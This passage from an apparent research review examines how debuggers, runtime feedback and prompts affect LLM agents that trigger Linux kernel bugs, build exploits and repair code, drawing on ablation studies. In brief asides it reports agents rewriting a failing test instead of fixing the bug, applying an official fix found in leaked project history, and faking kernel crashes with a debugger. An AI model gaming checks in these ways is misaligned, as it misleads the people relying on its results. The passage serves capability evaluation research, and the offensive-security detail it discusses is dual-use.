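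The prompt mattered too. Naptime raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's buffer overflow score from 0.01 to 0.26 at twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, and the score rose to 0.72, a larger gain than the framework had produced. They didn't report a single-reply run with the same sentence, so it's unclear how much of the original failure came from models not knowing what the task was.

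Other comparisons have the same problem. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes an agent framework that reproduced 428 of 841 publicly reported vulnerabilities, and reports that OpenAI's o3 model reproduced none without it. This is good evidence that testing a model on its own is a poor way to measure capability, but it doesn't show which part of the framework was necessary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim applies only to one test configuration if it doesn't say how the testers drew the capability out. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the setup moved scores on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version did.

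### Revision and reasoning without execution

One way to separate these factors is to let a model revise its work but never run it. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) did this with five models and five teaching exercises, using both the original code and a copy with meaningless variable and function names. A second model read each answer and asked for improvements, for up to 15 rounds, but the exchange included no results from running the exploit. No model produced a working exploit for the renamed programs, although GPT-4o's attempts typically had only one or two errors.

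In one exercise, the model had to redirect execution into the standard C library, and every attempt put the wrong number of filler bytes, or padding, before the address to be overwritten. An agent with a debugger could have measured this offset. Jin and colleagues suspected bad arithmetic, or a failure to connect the padding with the two addresses whose difference determines it. Many of the other errors don't seem to come from missing feedback. In 60% of attempts at a race-condition attack, which works only when the timing happens to be right, the exploit ran the attack only once. Three of the five models were also small even for the time, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

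Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much better controlled comparison in *SWE-Test*. They gave seven models the same 60 targets twice, using Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness both times. Each target was a branch deep inside a real C or C++ program, and the model had to write an input that made the program take that branch. In one condition the model had only the source code, and in the other it could also submit inputs to a checker. The checker returned a score of less than 1 for partial progress along a known path, 1 for reaching the right function, and 2 for taking the branch.

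The checker raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%, and all seven models improved. With it, models reached the right function in 75.2% of trials, up from 62.6%, and once there they took the branch 48.4% of the time, up from 30.8%. The gains varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 both went from 8.3% to 35.0%, while Qwen3.8-Max, by far the best model without feedback, went from 50.0% to 55.0%, a gain of three tasks.

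Shi and colleagues also varied how much one model, GLM-5.1, reasoned before acting. This separates two of the things that Naptime had changed together.

| GLM-5.1's reasoning effort | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 3.3% | 28.3% |
| High | 18.3% | 38.3% |

Feedback helped this model more than extra effort did. It added between 18 and 25 points at each effort setting, while going from low to high effort added 12 points without feedback and 13 with it. Each cell comes from one trial per task, so the dip at medium effort may well be due to chance.

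The benefit also depended on the harness. Under Terminus 2, a different general-purpose harness, GLM-5.1 passed 1.7% of tasks with or without the checker. Kimi-K2.6 queried the checker a median of 25.5 times there, against 4 under its own vendor's harness, but passed only 3.7% of tasks, against 16.7%. Feedback evidently doesn't help enough if the agent can't use it to improve its input. A numerical distance to the goal is also more help than an ordinary program gives, and making a program take a chosen branch is easier than corrupting its memory.

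### Taking execution out of a working agent

In *Co-RedTeam*, He, Fox and colleagues (2026) built a team of cooperating agents and removed its components one at a time. The agents could run shell commands and Python in an isolated container, browse code, consult security documents, check a planned command before running it, and store lessons from earlier tasks. The table gives success rates on three benchmarks, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row shows the model answering without tools or feedback.

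| Configuration | CyBench | BountyBench (exploit tasks) | CyberGym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 59.1% | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| No security documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 30.2% |
| No checking of commands | 52.3% | 42.5% | 28.3% |
| No memory of earlier tasks | 50.0% | 40.0% | 22.6% |
| No code browser | 47.5% | 42.5% | 27.9% |
| No execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Model alone | 13.6% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

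Removing execution hurt performance far more than removing anything else. Without it, the system did little better than the bare model on CyBench and no better on BountyBench, even though it kept its planning, memory and code browser. Those components seem to help mostly by making better use of what the target returns. This is the best evidence for Glazunov and Brand's general argument, because removing only execution reduced a capable agent almost to single-reply performance.

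Some of the fall on CyBench comes from the format of its tasks, which are taken from hacking competitions and require the solver to retrieve a secret string. An agent that can't run anything may understand a task and still be unable to finish it. He and colleagues left two non-executing baselines out of that benchmark because capturing the string requires execution. CyberGym is a fairer test because an agent can write a crashing input without running the target. The success rate there fell by a little over half. CyberGym is also the benchmark closest to memory corruption, although its tasks require only crash reproduction.

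*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a less drastic removal of tools. Its system searches for bugs with several agents and with fuzzers, programs that run a target on many mutated inputs. When an agent's inputs keep failing, the agent can trace which functions ran and where execution left the intended path. The full system found 36 of 40 bugs from the final of AIxCC, a competition in automated bug-finding, compared with 28 when it ran without the dynamic-analysis tools.

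The loss was entirely among the hard bugs, such as those behind long chains of function calls or hidden by other crashes. The system found 9 of these 12 with the tools and 1 without them. It found 27 of the other 28 either way, perhaps because the fuzzers, which stayed on, could find most of the easier ones. One of the hard bugs appeared only when the target parsed a time ending in 60 seconds, as in a leap second. A date check rejected most such times before they reached the faulty code. Tracing showed that this code wasn't running, and the agent then tried historical leap seconds until one got through, taking 127 iterations in all.

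An average over easy tasks could thus hide most of the value of feedback.

### Coverage as feedback

*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* describes PAGENT, a system that uses coverage as its main feedback. Before the agent starts, PAGENT analyses the source to find which functions an input can reach, and applies rules for 12 types of bug. For the suspect line, it gives the agent the name of the faulty function, a chain of calls leading there and a condition that a triggering input would have to violate. When an input fails, the agent receives the coverage figures, the running time and the entry point the program used. A very short run suggests that an early check rejected the input.

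One bug was in code for disassembling programs for the TIC30 processor family. The agent's input could easily end up in the code for a related family, TIC4X, and coverage data showed that it had. In another case, only 10% of a function had run. The agent inferred that parsing had stopped early and traced the problem to a zero it had put at byte 544 of its file.

PAGENT with the DeepSeek 3.2 model triggered 130 of 203 CyberGym bugs, or 64%. A GPT-5 agent from the original CyberGym tests triggered 56, even though it received a written description of each bug and a record of the function calls leading to the crash. PAGENT received only each bug's location in the code. But the two agents used different models and frameworks, so the gap of 74 doesn't measure the value of runtime feedback. Most of the gap comes from one project, the GNU binary tools, where PAGENT triggered 64 of 105 bugs and the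 GPT-5 agent triggered 19. Of the other 98 bugs, PAGENT triggered 66 and the GPT-5 agent 37.

In the ablation, removing dynamic analysis cut the number of successes by about 25% with DeepSeek 3.1 and 42% with DeepSeek 3.2, which would leave the better version with roughly 75 bugs. Static analysis mattered about as much. Compared with no guidance of either kind, it raised the number of successes by 133% with DeepSeek 3.1 and 58% with DeepSeek 3.2. The newer model may have been able to work out more of the program's structure for itself but still needed to see what happened when the program ran, though this is a guess based on only two models.

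PAGENT produced 32 inputs that crashed the patched version of the target as well as the vulnerable one, so they exposed either an incomplete fix or a different bug. The PAGENT paper attributes this mainly to coverage feedback, which encouraged the agent to explore more code around the assigned bug. Since a crash on the vulnerable version counts as a success, some of PAGENT's successes may not involve the assigned bug.

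These 2026 results are strong evidence that agents need to run the target, but they don't show that agents need a debugger, because none of the experiments removed only the debugger. Pu and colleagues did do this, with GDB.

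## The view that a debugger mostly confirms what the agent already believes

Pu and colleagues took GDB away from agents that were trying to trigger Linux kernel bugs, but left their other tools. One configuration triggered 47% of the bugs with or without GDB, and the other went from 56% with it to 55% without it. The researchers concluded that agents mostly use a debugger to check ideas they have already formed by reading code, and that success depends on whether those ideas are right.

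### The experiment

The 100 bugs came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel, so someone had already exploited every one of them. That isn't true of published kernel bugs in general. Pu and colleagues started with 116 cases and kept those whose fix was in the main Linux source and whose vulnerable kernel would start in their virtual machine.

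For each bug, they built the kernel as it stood one change before the fix. They gave the agent the fix, including the developer's commit message describing the change, and up to ten hours to write a program that crashed the kernel. The agent could run, restart and inspect the virtual machine and browse the kernel source, but it had no internet access.

The two configurations were GPT-5.1 Codex Max at extra-high reasoning effort (XHigh) and GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort (Medium). XHigh was more successful, faster and cheaper, averaging 19 minutes and $4.02 per bug, compared with 34 minutes and $4.66 for Medium. The two differ in both model and reasoning effort, but this doesn't affect the ablations, which compare each configuration with itself.

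A run counted as a success if the kernel crashed. The researchers read XHigh's successful runs to confirm that the crashes came from the right bug, and used a script to score the others. They counted four runs as failures because an agent had used the debugger to produce an artificial crash.

When the researchers removed GDB, they also told the agents not to install or use any interactive debugger. They then checked the recorded commands and found that the agents had complied.

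### What the agents did with GDB

When the agents had GDB, they used it often, for about 24 of XHigh's 130 tool calls per bug and 23 of Medium's 165. XHigh set breakpoints in 62 of the 100 cases and Medium in 60, and the kernel reached at least one breakpoint in nearly all of these cases. The agents then read a few variables and moved on. They issued only three commands to step through code in all.

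Among failed runs that set a breakpoint, the kernel reached one in all 29 of XHigh's and 18 of Medium's 22. Pu and colleagues infer that getting the kernel to execute the relevant code is usually not the obstacle. This is probably right, but reaching a breakpoint supports the inference only if the breakpoint is in the relevant code. An agent that has misunderstood the bug may set it in the wrong function, which the kernel may call for reasons unrelated to the agent's program.

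The researchers also read ten XHigh runs that had succeeded with GDB. The agents sometimes had trouble reading a variable because the compiler had optimised it away, but they generally found another way to get the value. They rarely made substantive corrections to the triggering program because of what they learned. Most inspections confirmed that the program had reached the intended code or had changed a kernel value as expected.

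Suppose an agent believes that a sequence of system calls will leave an object's reference count, the kernel's tally of pointers in use, at zero. It stops the kernel in a debugger, reads a zero and carries on with the same program. A reading of one would have been useful because the agent would have had to change its plan. If the agent's beliefs about such values are right 95% of the time, only one inspection in 20 will change what it does next, and running the program might have exposed some of those errors anyway.

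Ten runs is a small sample, and the researchers don't say how many of them contained a correction. Even if GDB produced an important correction in one of every five successful runs, a random sample of ten would include no such run about 11% of the time.

### Root-cause analysis

Pu and colleagues argue that success depends mainly on root-cause analysis. Here this means working out from the patch which object the kernel mishandles and which operations lead to the error. They found that if the agent gets this wrong, GDB rarely helps it correct the mistake.

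Some of the researchers' evidence comes from bugs that no agent triggered in any setting. Thirteen of these bugs had a public write-up of a working exploit, so the researchers could compare the agent's reasoning with the real cause. The agent's analysis was wrong or incomplete for eight of them. It failed on two others because it couldn't get the timing right for a race condition, and on the remaining three because of problems with the test environment, such as a missing kernel setting.

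In one of the eight, the patch blocked a way of deactivating a "set", an object the kernel uses to filter network traffic, and the commit message also mentioned sets. The agents concluded that the kernel was freeing a set while a background clean-up task still had a pointer to it, and they tried to reproduce that. The published exploit corrupts a related object called a chain, which neither the patch nor the message mentioned. GDB would have let the agents examine any set, but they had no reason to look at a chain.

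Another bug was solved only once, by XHigh with a simplified prompt. It required the kernel to use encryption code that queues its requests. The successful agent found this requirement by searching the kernel's encryption source, then forced the kernel to use the queuing code. The other agents mostly read interface definitions, which don't show the requirement. A debugger would have helped only an agent that already suspected the encryption code.

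These cases make the explanation plausible, but they can't show how often GDB is necessary. The 13 failures come from bugs that no agent triggered in any setting, even with GDB, so they exclude any bug that an agent triggered with a debugger's help. Finding such bugs would require a list of those that agents triggered with GDB but not without it, which the researchers don't provide.

Race conditions are a clearer example of a problem that inspection doesn't solve. XHigh triggered 7 of the 24 race-condition bugs (29%) and 49 of the other 76 (64%). To trigger a race, the agent has to make two operations overlap, often within a very short window. A debugger can confirm that both operations run, but pausing the kernel changes their timing.

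### What happened when other things were removed

Pu and colleagues ran three more ablations on the same 100 bugs, each starting from the full setup. They also repeated the full XHigh run unchanged.

| Setup | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full setup | 56% | 47% |
| Full setup, repeated | 52% | not repeated |
| No GDB | 55% | 47% |
| Simpler prompt | 50% | 46% |
| No specialised command-line utilities | 46% | 50% |
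| No commit messages | 39% | 36% |

Of the ablations, removing the commit messages reduced performance by far the most. The agents still had the changed code but not the developer's explanation of what was wrong with it. The researchers report that without the messages, XHigh failed to trigger 23 bugs that it had triggered with them, and triggered 6 that it had missed with them. Medium lost 18 and gained 7. If the messages made no difference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 0.25% of the time for XHigh and about 4% for Medium.

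The size of the loss also depended on what the message had revealed. Thirteen messages didn't mention a triggerable bug, and without those XHigh lost one success and gained another. Another 79 mentioned a bug but not how to trigger it, and without those XHigh lost 19 successes and gained 4. Only eight gave concrete steps, so the agents seem to have used the messages mostly to work out what kind of error to look for, rather than as instructions to copy. This fits the argument about root causes.

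The simpler prompt kept the technical instructions but dropped the general advice, such as reading code before running anything and testing hypotheses against evidence. Success rates fell a little, and the agents' use of GDB changed completely. The researchers report how many successful and failed runs set a breakpoint under each prompt, so readers can calculate the success rates with and without a breakpoint.

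| Configuration and prompt | Success rate with a breakpoint | Success rate without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| XHigh, full prompt | 33 of 62 (53%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| XHigh, simpler prompt | 5 of 21 (24%) | 45 of 79 (57%) |
| Medium, full prompt | 38 of 60 (63%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Medium, simpler prompt | 1 of 9 (11%) | 45 of 91 (49%) |

Medium's success rate stayed the same when the researchers removed GDB, even though its runs that used the debugger under the full prompt had succeeded nearly three times as often as those that didn't. Under the simpler prompt, runs that used the debugger succeeded less often than those that didn't. The prompt's effect on when agents opened the debugger probably explains the reversal. Agents advised to validate their ideas used it routinely, including in runs that were already going well, while agents without that advice mostly saved it for bugs they were stuck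 on. Logs of debugger use are therefore a poor guide to what the debugger contributes, which is a good reason to run an ablation.

The third ablation removed the utilities that configure parts of the kernel such as packet filtering and traffic control. More than half of the successful triggering programs had relied on these utilities. The agents adapted by reading more source code and making the same requests directly from C. One agent had built a network message incorrectly and avoided the problem by using the packet-filter utility. Without the utility, it read the kernel function that receives such messages, found its mistake and triggered the bug.

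Agents may compensate for a missing debugger in the same way. Removing one tool measures only what it adds to the others, so if two tools can replace each other, removing them one at a time will make both look unnecessary. The researchers never removed GDB and the utilities together.

### The feedback that remained

Without GDB, the agents could still run programs, read the console and restart from a snapshot. They could also read files that Linux provides for inspecting the kernel's internal state. In the full setup, XHigh read such files in 31 cases and Medium in 33, for example to see which encryption code the kernel had available.

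The agents without GDB didn't find a full replacement for it. A few tried the kernel's own tracing facilities, but these were disabled. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that a detailed view of the kernel's internals isn't a key factor in success. That is a fair conclusion about triggering bugs, but the result is little evidence of how the agents would have done without the console or the restarts.

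The kernel also included a sanitizer, KASAN, which reports memory corruption in the console. Without these reports, an agent might need a debugger to notice that it had silently corrupted memory. The researchers thus tested the debugger in a setting where KASAN already performed one of its most useful functions. However, KASAN can't explain why an input fails to reach the bug, so GDB could still help before the first bad access.

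Removing a debugger is a very different experiment from removing runtime feedback. When He and colleagues stopped their agents from executing anything, success on CyberGym fell by more than half. The two studies used different models and targets, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Their findings don't conflict, though, because an agent can depend heavily on running its target and still gain little from pausing it in a debugger.

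The agents also had the complete kernel source. Pu and colleagues present their ablations partly as a way to judge how agents would do on closed-source systems or platforms without a debugger. The GDB result supports conclusions only about platforms without a debugger. An agent that has no source must recover the program's structure from machine code, and reading actual values in a debugger may help much more with that.

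### A crash as the measure of success

The agents had to crash the kernel, which requires few of the facts a debugger is best at supplying. For example, a bug might let a program write eight bytes past the end of an object. To set off KASAN, the agent only has to make the write happen. It doesn't matter which object is next in memory, what the eight bytes contain or where the kernel's code is loaded. To turn the same write into a primitive, the agent would have to control at least some of these things.

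The result is therefore about triggering bugs, and it may not extend to building primitives. It may not extend to other security work either, since in *DebugHarness* (2026) an agent that repairs vulnerabilities fixed 89.5% of them with its debugging tools and 77.0% without them.

### How much one run can show

Repeating the XHigh run makes it possible to estimate how much of any difference is due to chance. The agent exploited eleven bugs only in the first run and seven only in the second, so 18 of the 100 bugs changed outcome with the same setup.

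To compare two runs on the same bugs, count +1 for each bug that only the first run triggered, −1 for each that only the second triggered, and 0 for the rest. The average is the difference in success rate, here 4 percentage points. If *b* bugs fell only in the first run and *c* only in the second, out of *n* in total, the standard error of that difference is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{18 - 0.16} \approx 0.042,$$

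or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on each side, or 8.3 points.

If the GDB ablation was equally noisy, XHigh's one-point fall is compatible with an effect between a loss of about 9 points and a gain of about 7. Medium's unchanged score would be compatible with a loss or gain of up to 8 points. Averaging the two configurations narrows the range to between a 6-point loss and a 5-point gain, if their errors are independent and Medium is as noisy as XHigh. XHigh's 55% without GDB is also between its two scores with GDB, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

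The one-point fall could also be the net result of larger gains and losses. Without GDB, XHigh might have lost ten bugs and gained nine others, or lost one and gained none. Pu and colleagues give such paired counts for the commit messages but not for GDB.

A single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of noise, but other repeated experiments give similar figures. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 five times on 25 Linux kernel tasks, giving it an existing program that triggers the bug as a starting point. It solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 tasks, a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points in the solve rate. With four times as many tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would halve to 3.6 points. The 18 bugs whose outcome changed for XHigh imply a standard deviation of about 3 points for a single run.

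Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on ordinary software repairs. They ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes them produce the same words every time, didn't remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and the agents then tried different solutions.

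More repetitions would measure GDB's effect much more precisely. If results vary as much as they did between XHigh's two runs, an experiment on these 100 bugs would need about six runs with GDB and six without to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 5 points. At XHigh's average cost, those runs would total roughly $4,800. Detecting a 2-point loss would take about 36 runs of each kind and cost roughly $29,000. Fewer runs are needed with a larger set of tasks. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on 500 software tasks takes about nine runs.

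Pu and colleagues report that XHigh's ten-point fall in another ablation, which removed the command-line utilities, was not statistically significant. Their test treated the two runs as though they were on unrelated sets of bugs, so it did not compare each bug's results across the runs. By the same calculation as above, ten points is more than twice the standard error between identical runs, so the utilities may well have mattered to XHigh, although Medium did slightly better without them.

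A very large effect of GDB is much harder to reconcile with the data. Removing the commit messages lowered XHigh's score by 17 points on the same bugs, and a drop that large from removing GDB would almost certainly have been visible in a single run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that, for these two models, a description of the bug helped more than a debugger in triggering it. It does not establish whether GDB had no effect or helped trigger about five more bugs in every hundred.

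## The view that the debugger's interface and the model's training decide its value

An agent may gain little from a debugger because the debugger has little to add, or because the agent uses it badly. Programmers built debuggers for people, who can watch the source code in one window while they step through it in another. A language model has to keep track of where the program has stopped, pick out what matters from long text output and choose its next command based on the debugging examples in its training data. On this view, a debugger helps only if its output suits the model and the model has learned to use it. If so, taking a debugger away from an agent that uses it badly doesn't show how much the debugger could help.

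Most of the controlled evidence comes from ordinary bug repair in Python and Java, not from exploit building. The agent has the source code and must change it to make a set of tests pass. Many of the tasks are from SWE-bench, which collects real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The usual debugger is pdb, which is included with Python.

### Early results with pdb

Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) built *debug-gym*, an environment for testing how well models can use pdb. The agent can view files, rewrite code and send commands to pdb. They compared this agent with one that could only rewrite the code, run it and read the error messages.

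Willison (2025) reports the best results, which came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the collection. The model fixed 37.2% of the bugs without the debugger, 48.4% with it, and 52.1% when the debugger became available only after the fifth rewrite. Perhaps the agent could fix the easy bugs faster without stopping to inspect them.

Daxerer and colleagues note that access to pdb also helped the reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini but lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Microsoft's article *Debug-gym* suggests that models struggle with debuggers because their training data contain few examples of step-by-step debugging. That may be true, but the models that improved were also better at reasoning in general, so the results don't show that familiarity with debuggers caused the difference.

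*SWE-PDB* (Liu, Hu and Xia, 2026) tested the role of training more directly. According to Magnuson and colleagues, it found that untrained models with access to pdb seldom used the commands for inspecting a running program, and that training significantly improved both their use of the debugger and their success at repairs. This is what the view predicts, but training on repair sessions can also make a model better at repairs in general, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show that better debugging caused it.

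### Putting something between the model and the debugger

Several groups have changed the debugger's interface instead of the model. InspectCoder puts software between the agent and pdb to track the session's state. Daxerer and colleagues report that it repaired 67.9% of programs with this layer and 25.7% when the agent used pdb directly. In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026), the agent examines a record of a whole function call at once rather than one line at a time. A basic agent with this interface and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, at $1.28 per task. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a system in which one agent diagnoses the bug by running the program and another writes the fix. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the system beat the comparison agents by 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points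 on average. The last two results compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the debugger's effect.

*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of giving an agent the same debugger. In one, the main agent received the debugger commands directly, alongside its usual tools for reading, editing and running code. In the other, it asked a helper agent questions in plain English, such as what value a variable had at a certain line. The helper used the same model and could read files but not edit them. It ran the debugger for up to 25 steps and returned an answer with the values it had seen.

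A single command started the debugging session by building the project, launching the failing test, attaching the debugger and setting the first breakpoints. Garg and Huang had first made each step a separate command, but the sessions often failed or timed out.

In one Python task, a library function was supposed to return the current time but sometimes returned 1 January 1970. The agent without a debugger added print statements, never found the cause and rewrote the test instead. The helper paused the program, looked at the returned value and saw the wrong date.

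The main comparison used 186 Java bugs and three models. In one version, the main agent couldn't edit files until it had called the helper.

| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger commands given directly | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Helper agent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Helper agent, no editing before first use | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

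Sonnet fixed about 120 of the 186 bugs with direct access to the debugger, down from 141 without it. Garg and Huang found that the agent had called a debugger command on only 17 bugs. If that count is for Sonnet, as it seems to be, the drop didn't come from using a badly presented debugger. The agent fixed 14 of those 17 bugs, up from 11 without the debugger. On the other 169, where it never used the debugger, its fixes fell from about 130 to 106. The extra tool descriptions may have changed how it worked, or something else may have gone wrong in that one run.

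The helper alone raised scores by only 2 to 5 points, which could be chance, since each setup was run only once. The larger gains, of 10 to 13 points, came from the rule against early editing. This rule raised the share of bugs on which the main agent called the helper from 65–70% to about 99%. It also made the agent investigate before changing anything, which might help even without a debugger. Garg and Huang didn't test a helper that could only read code, so it's unclear whether the gains came from using the debugger more or from investigating first.

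Extra computation could explain GPT-5's result, because the model used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the helper and the rule. This explanation is less convincing for Sonnet, whose token use rose by only about 13%.

Garg and Huang also examined 50 of GPT-5's failed runs. In 18, the helper couldn't start a debugging session, mostly because the project or test didn't build. A better interface might have prevented some of these failures. In another 17, the helper answered the question correctly, but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix.

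Without the rule, models differed greatly in how often they called the helper on 400 Python tasks. GPT-5 called it on 61.4% of tasks, and its score rose by 5.0 points. Haiku called it on 33.2% and gained 4.2 points. Sonnet called it on 8.1%, down from 70.4% on the Java bugs, and gained 0.8 points. Garg and Huang suggest that some models are more confident of fixing Python by reading the code or adding print statements, which is probably how they learned to do it.

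Requiring the debugger first gave the best results here, but in debug-gym the best result came from withholding it until after five rewrites. The models, languages and tasks differed, so neither result supports a general rule about when an agent should open a debugger.

### Replacing the shell with a debugger

Garg and Huang's agents kept their ordinary tools in every setup. Magnuson and colleagues replaced the shell, which lets an agent run any command, with a debugger. They tested two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ran each setup three times.

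The debugger agent had a pdb session that stayed open between commands and a limited way to run Python for setup. Both agents could search, read and edit the code and run the tests, so the debugger agent still had some ordinary runtime feedback. Each run allowed ten blocks of 50 turns, and a written summary carried the agent's progress from one block to the next.

Early versions of the debugger agent often edited code without inspecting anything, then alternated between failing tests and more blind edits. Magnuson and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea behind Garg and Huang's rule. In each block, the debugger agent couldn't edit until one debugger command had succeeded. The shell agent had no such restriction, so the two setups differed in more than the tool each agent used.

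A third agent had both the shell and the debugger, without the restriction on editing. The table gives the average single-run success rate and pass@2, the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds.

| Agent | GPT-OSS, one run | GPT-OSS, two runs | Nemotron, one run | Nemotron, two runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shell | 56.7% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| Debugger | 40.3% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 55.9% |
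| Shell and debugger | 57.9% | 65.3% | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| One shell run and one debugger run | | 60.0% | | 60.3% |

Replacing the shell with the debugger lowered GPT-OSS's score by 16.4 points and Nemotron's by 7.1. Adding the debugger while keeping the shell raised their scores by 1.2 and 1.4 points, which could be chance. The losses therefore came from removing the shell, and the debugger did no visible harm. The two models did equally well with only a shell but not with only a debugger, which fits the idea that a debugger's value depends on the model. GPT-OSS also used about twice as many tokens per solved task with the debugger as with the shell, while Nemotron used a similar number with either.

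The models' training may have favoured the shell. Magnuson and colleagues don't know how much either model was trained with each tool. Nemotron's developer lists SWE-bench Verified among the sources for its agent training, so Nemotron may even have been trained on these tasks with a shell.

Small details of the interface mattered too. The models sometimes called an editing tool by a plausible name that didn't exist, such as "search_replace" instead of "replace_text". Magnuson and colleagues made the system accept both names, so these calls no longer failed.

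The shell also gave access to the project's history, which the test should have hidden. In an early run, Nemotron searched the history, found the official fix and applied it. The researchers then removed the history from every task.

### Why the debugger seemed to have a speciality

A weaker tool can still be worth having if it solves tasks that the stronger one can't. To check for this, Magnuson and colleagues extended pass@k to a group of *k* different agents, each of which runs once. If each agent has made *n* runs at a task and agent *m* has succeeded *c*ₘ times, the estimated chance that at least one of them succeeds is

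$$\text{pass}_X\text{@}k = 1 - \prod_{m=1}^{k}\frac{n-c_m}{n}$$

Each fraction is the share of that agent's runs that failed. Multiplying the fractions gives the chance that every agent fails, if the runs are independent.

Suppose the shell agent solves a task in two of its three runs and the debugger agent in one of three. There are nine ways to pair a shell run with a debugger run. The shell agent failed once and the debugger agent twice, so two of the nine pairs contain no success, and

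$$\text{pass}_X\text{@}2 = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.78.$$

Averaging this figure over all 500 tasks gives the last row of the table.

Two runs usually solve more tasks than one, so the gain from adding a debugger run should be compared with the gain from adding a second shell run. For Nemotron, one shell run solves 56.7% of tasks. Adding a debugger run raises the total to 60.3%, or about 18 more tasks, while adding a second shell run raises it to 62.7%, or about 30 more. Because repeating the same shell agent adds more tasks, the debugger's 18 are not enough to show that it is good at a particular kind of bug. With GPT-OSS, a debugger run adds about 17 tasks and a second shell run adds about 40.

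These averages can't rule out that the debugger is better for a few tasks, and three runs per agent are too few to identify those tasks reliably. The debugger agent also didn't catch up on tasks with larger official fixes, although only 22 of the 500 tasks required changes to three or more files.

The same doubt applies to InspectCoder. Its developers report that it solved 33 tasks that none of four systems without a live debugger solved. Because each system ran only once, some of the 33 may be due to luck, as Magnuson and colleagues point out.

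Magnuson and colleagues' pilot experiment was also misleading. In one run of each setup, Nemotron solved 285 tasks with the debugger and 278 with the shell, the reverse of the later result. They attribute much of the pilot's pattern to chance. Something in the setup had probably changed too, because the debugger agent's score fell from 57.0% in the pilot to an average of 49.6% in three later runs, which had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

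The pilot also tried a debugging helper like Garg and Huang's. Both models solved fewer tasks with it than with the shell, with Nemotron solving 262 and GPT-OSS 269. One run of each is weak evidence, but it's a reason not to assume the gains on Java bugs will recur elsewhere.

### Newer models can use a debugger but seldom choose to

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues tested Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 on short Python programs with one faulty line each. They planted 610 faults and also made the programs less familiar by rewriting them without changing their behaviour, for example by restructuring loops. The agent only had to name the faulty line.

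On the rewritten programs, the models found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults without running anything. When the prompt told them to gather evidence with a script runner and a debugger, Luna 6 rose from 96.7% to 98.8% and Qwen 3.8 from 97.9% to 99.2%. Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9% but used about 18 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, Luna 6 reached 98.2% and Qwen 3.8 reached 99.1%, even though no model opened the debugger in more than 6.2% of its runs.

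Luna 6 and Sol 6.1 used the debugger in every run when told to, averaging about 12 and 8 debugger actions. They could therefore operate it, even though they tended to avoid it when it was optional. They may have learned in training to prefer scripts, or correctly judged that a script was enough. The programs are too easy to show which explanation is right, because there was almost nothing left for a debugger to improve.

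### Training security agents

Researchers have also trained models for security work, mostly on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or solves a puzzle to obtain a secret string. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this without running any real programs. They collected 6,188 published CTF solutions and used two copies of a language model to act out the solving process. One copy played the competitor, and the other played the computer's terminal, making up the response to each command. The terminal copy had the published solution and the secret string, and it could give short hints when the competitor was stuck.

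The researchers kept 9,464 of these simulated sessions, trained models on them and tested the models on real, working challenges. Since nothing runs in a simulated session, any memory contents it shows are either copied from the published solution or invented. A model could learn from such sessions which command to try next and how to respond to an error, but they would be a poor way to learn how an address in a debugger relates to the one an exploit needs.

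The same team used real execution in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). They built working containers for 658 challenges, let models attempt them and kept 486 successful sessions for training. The table gives the average success rate of Qwen3 models on 323 test challenges.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on 9,464 simulated sessions | Trained on 486 real sessions |
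|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

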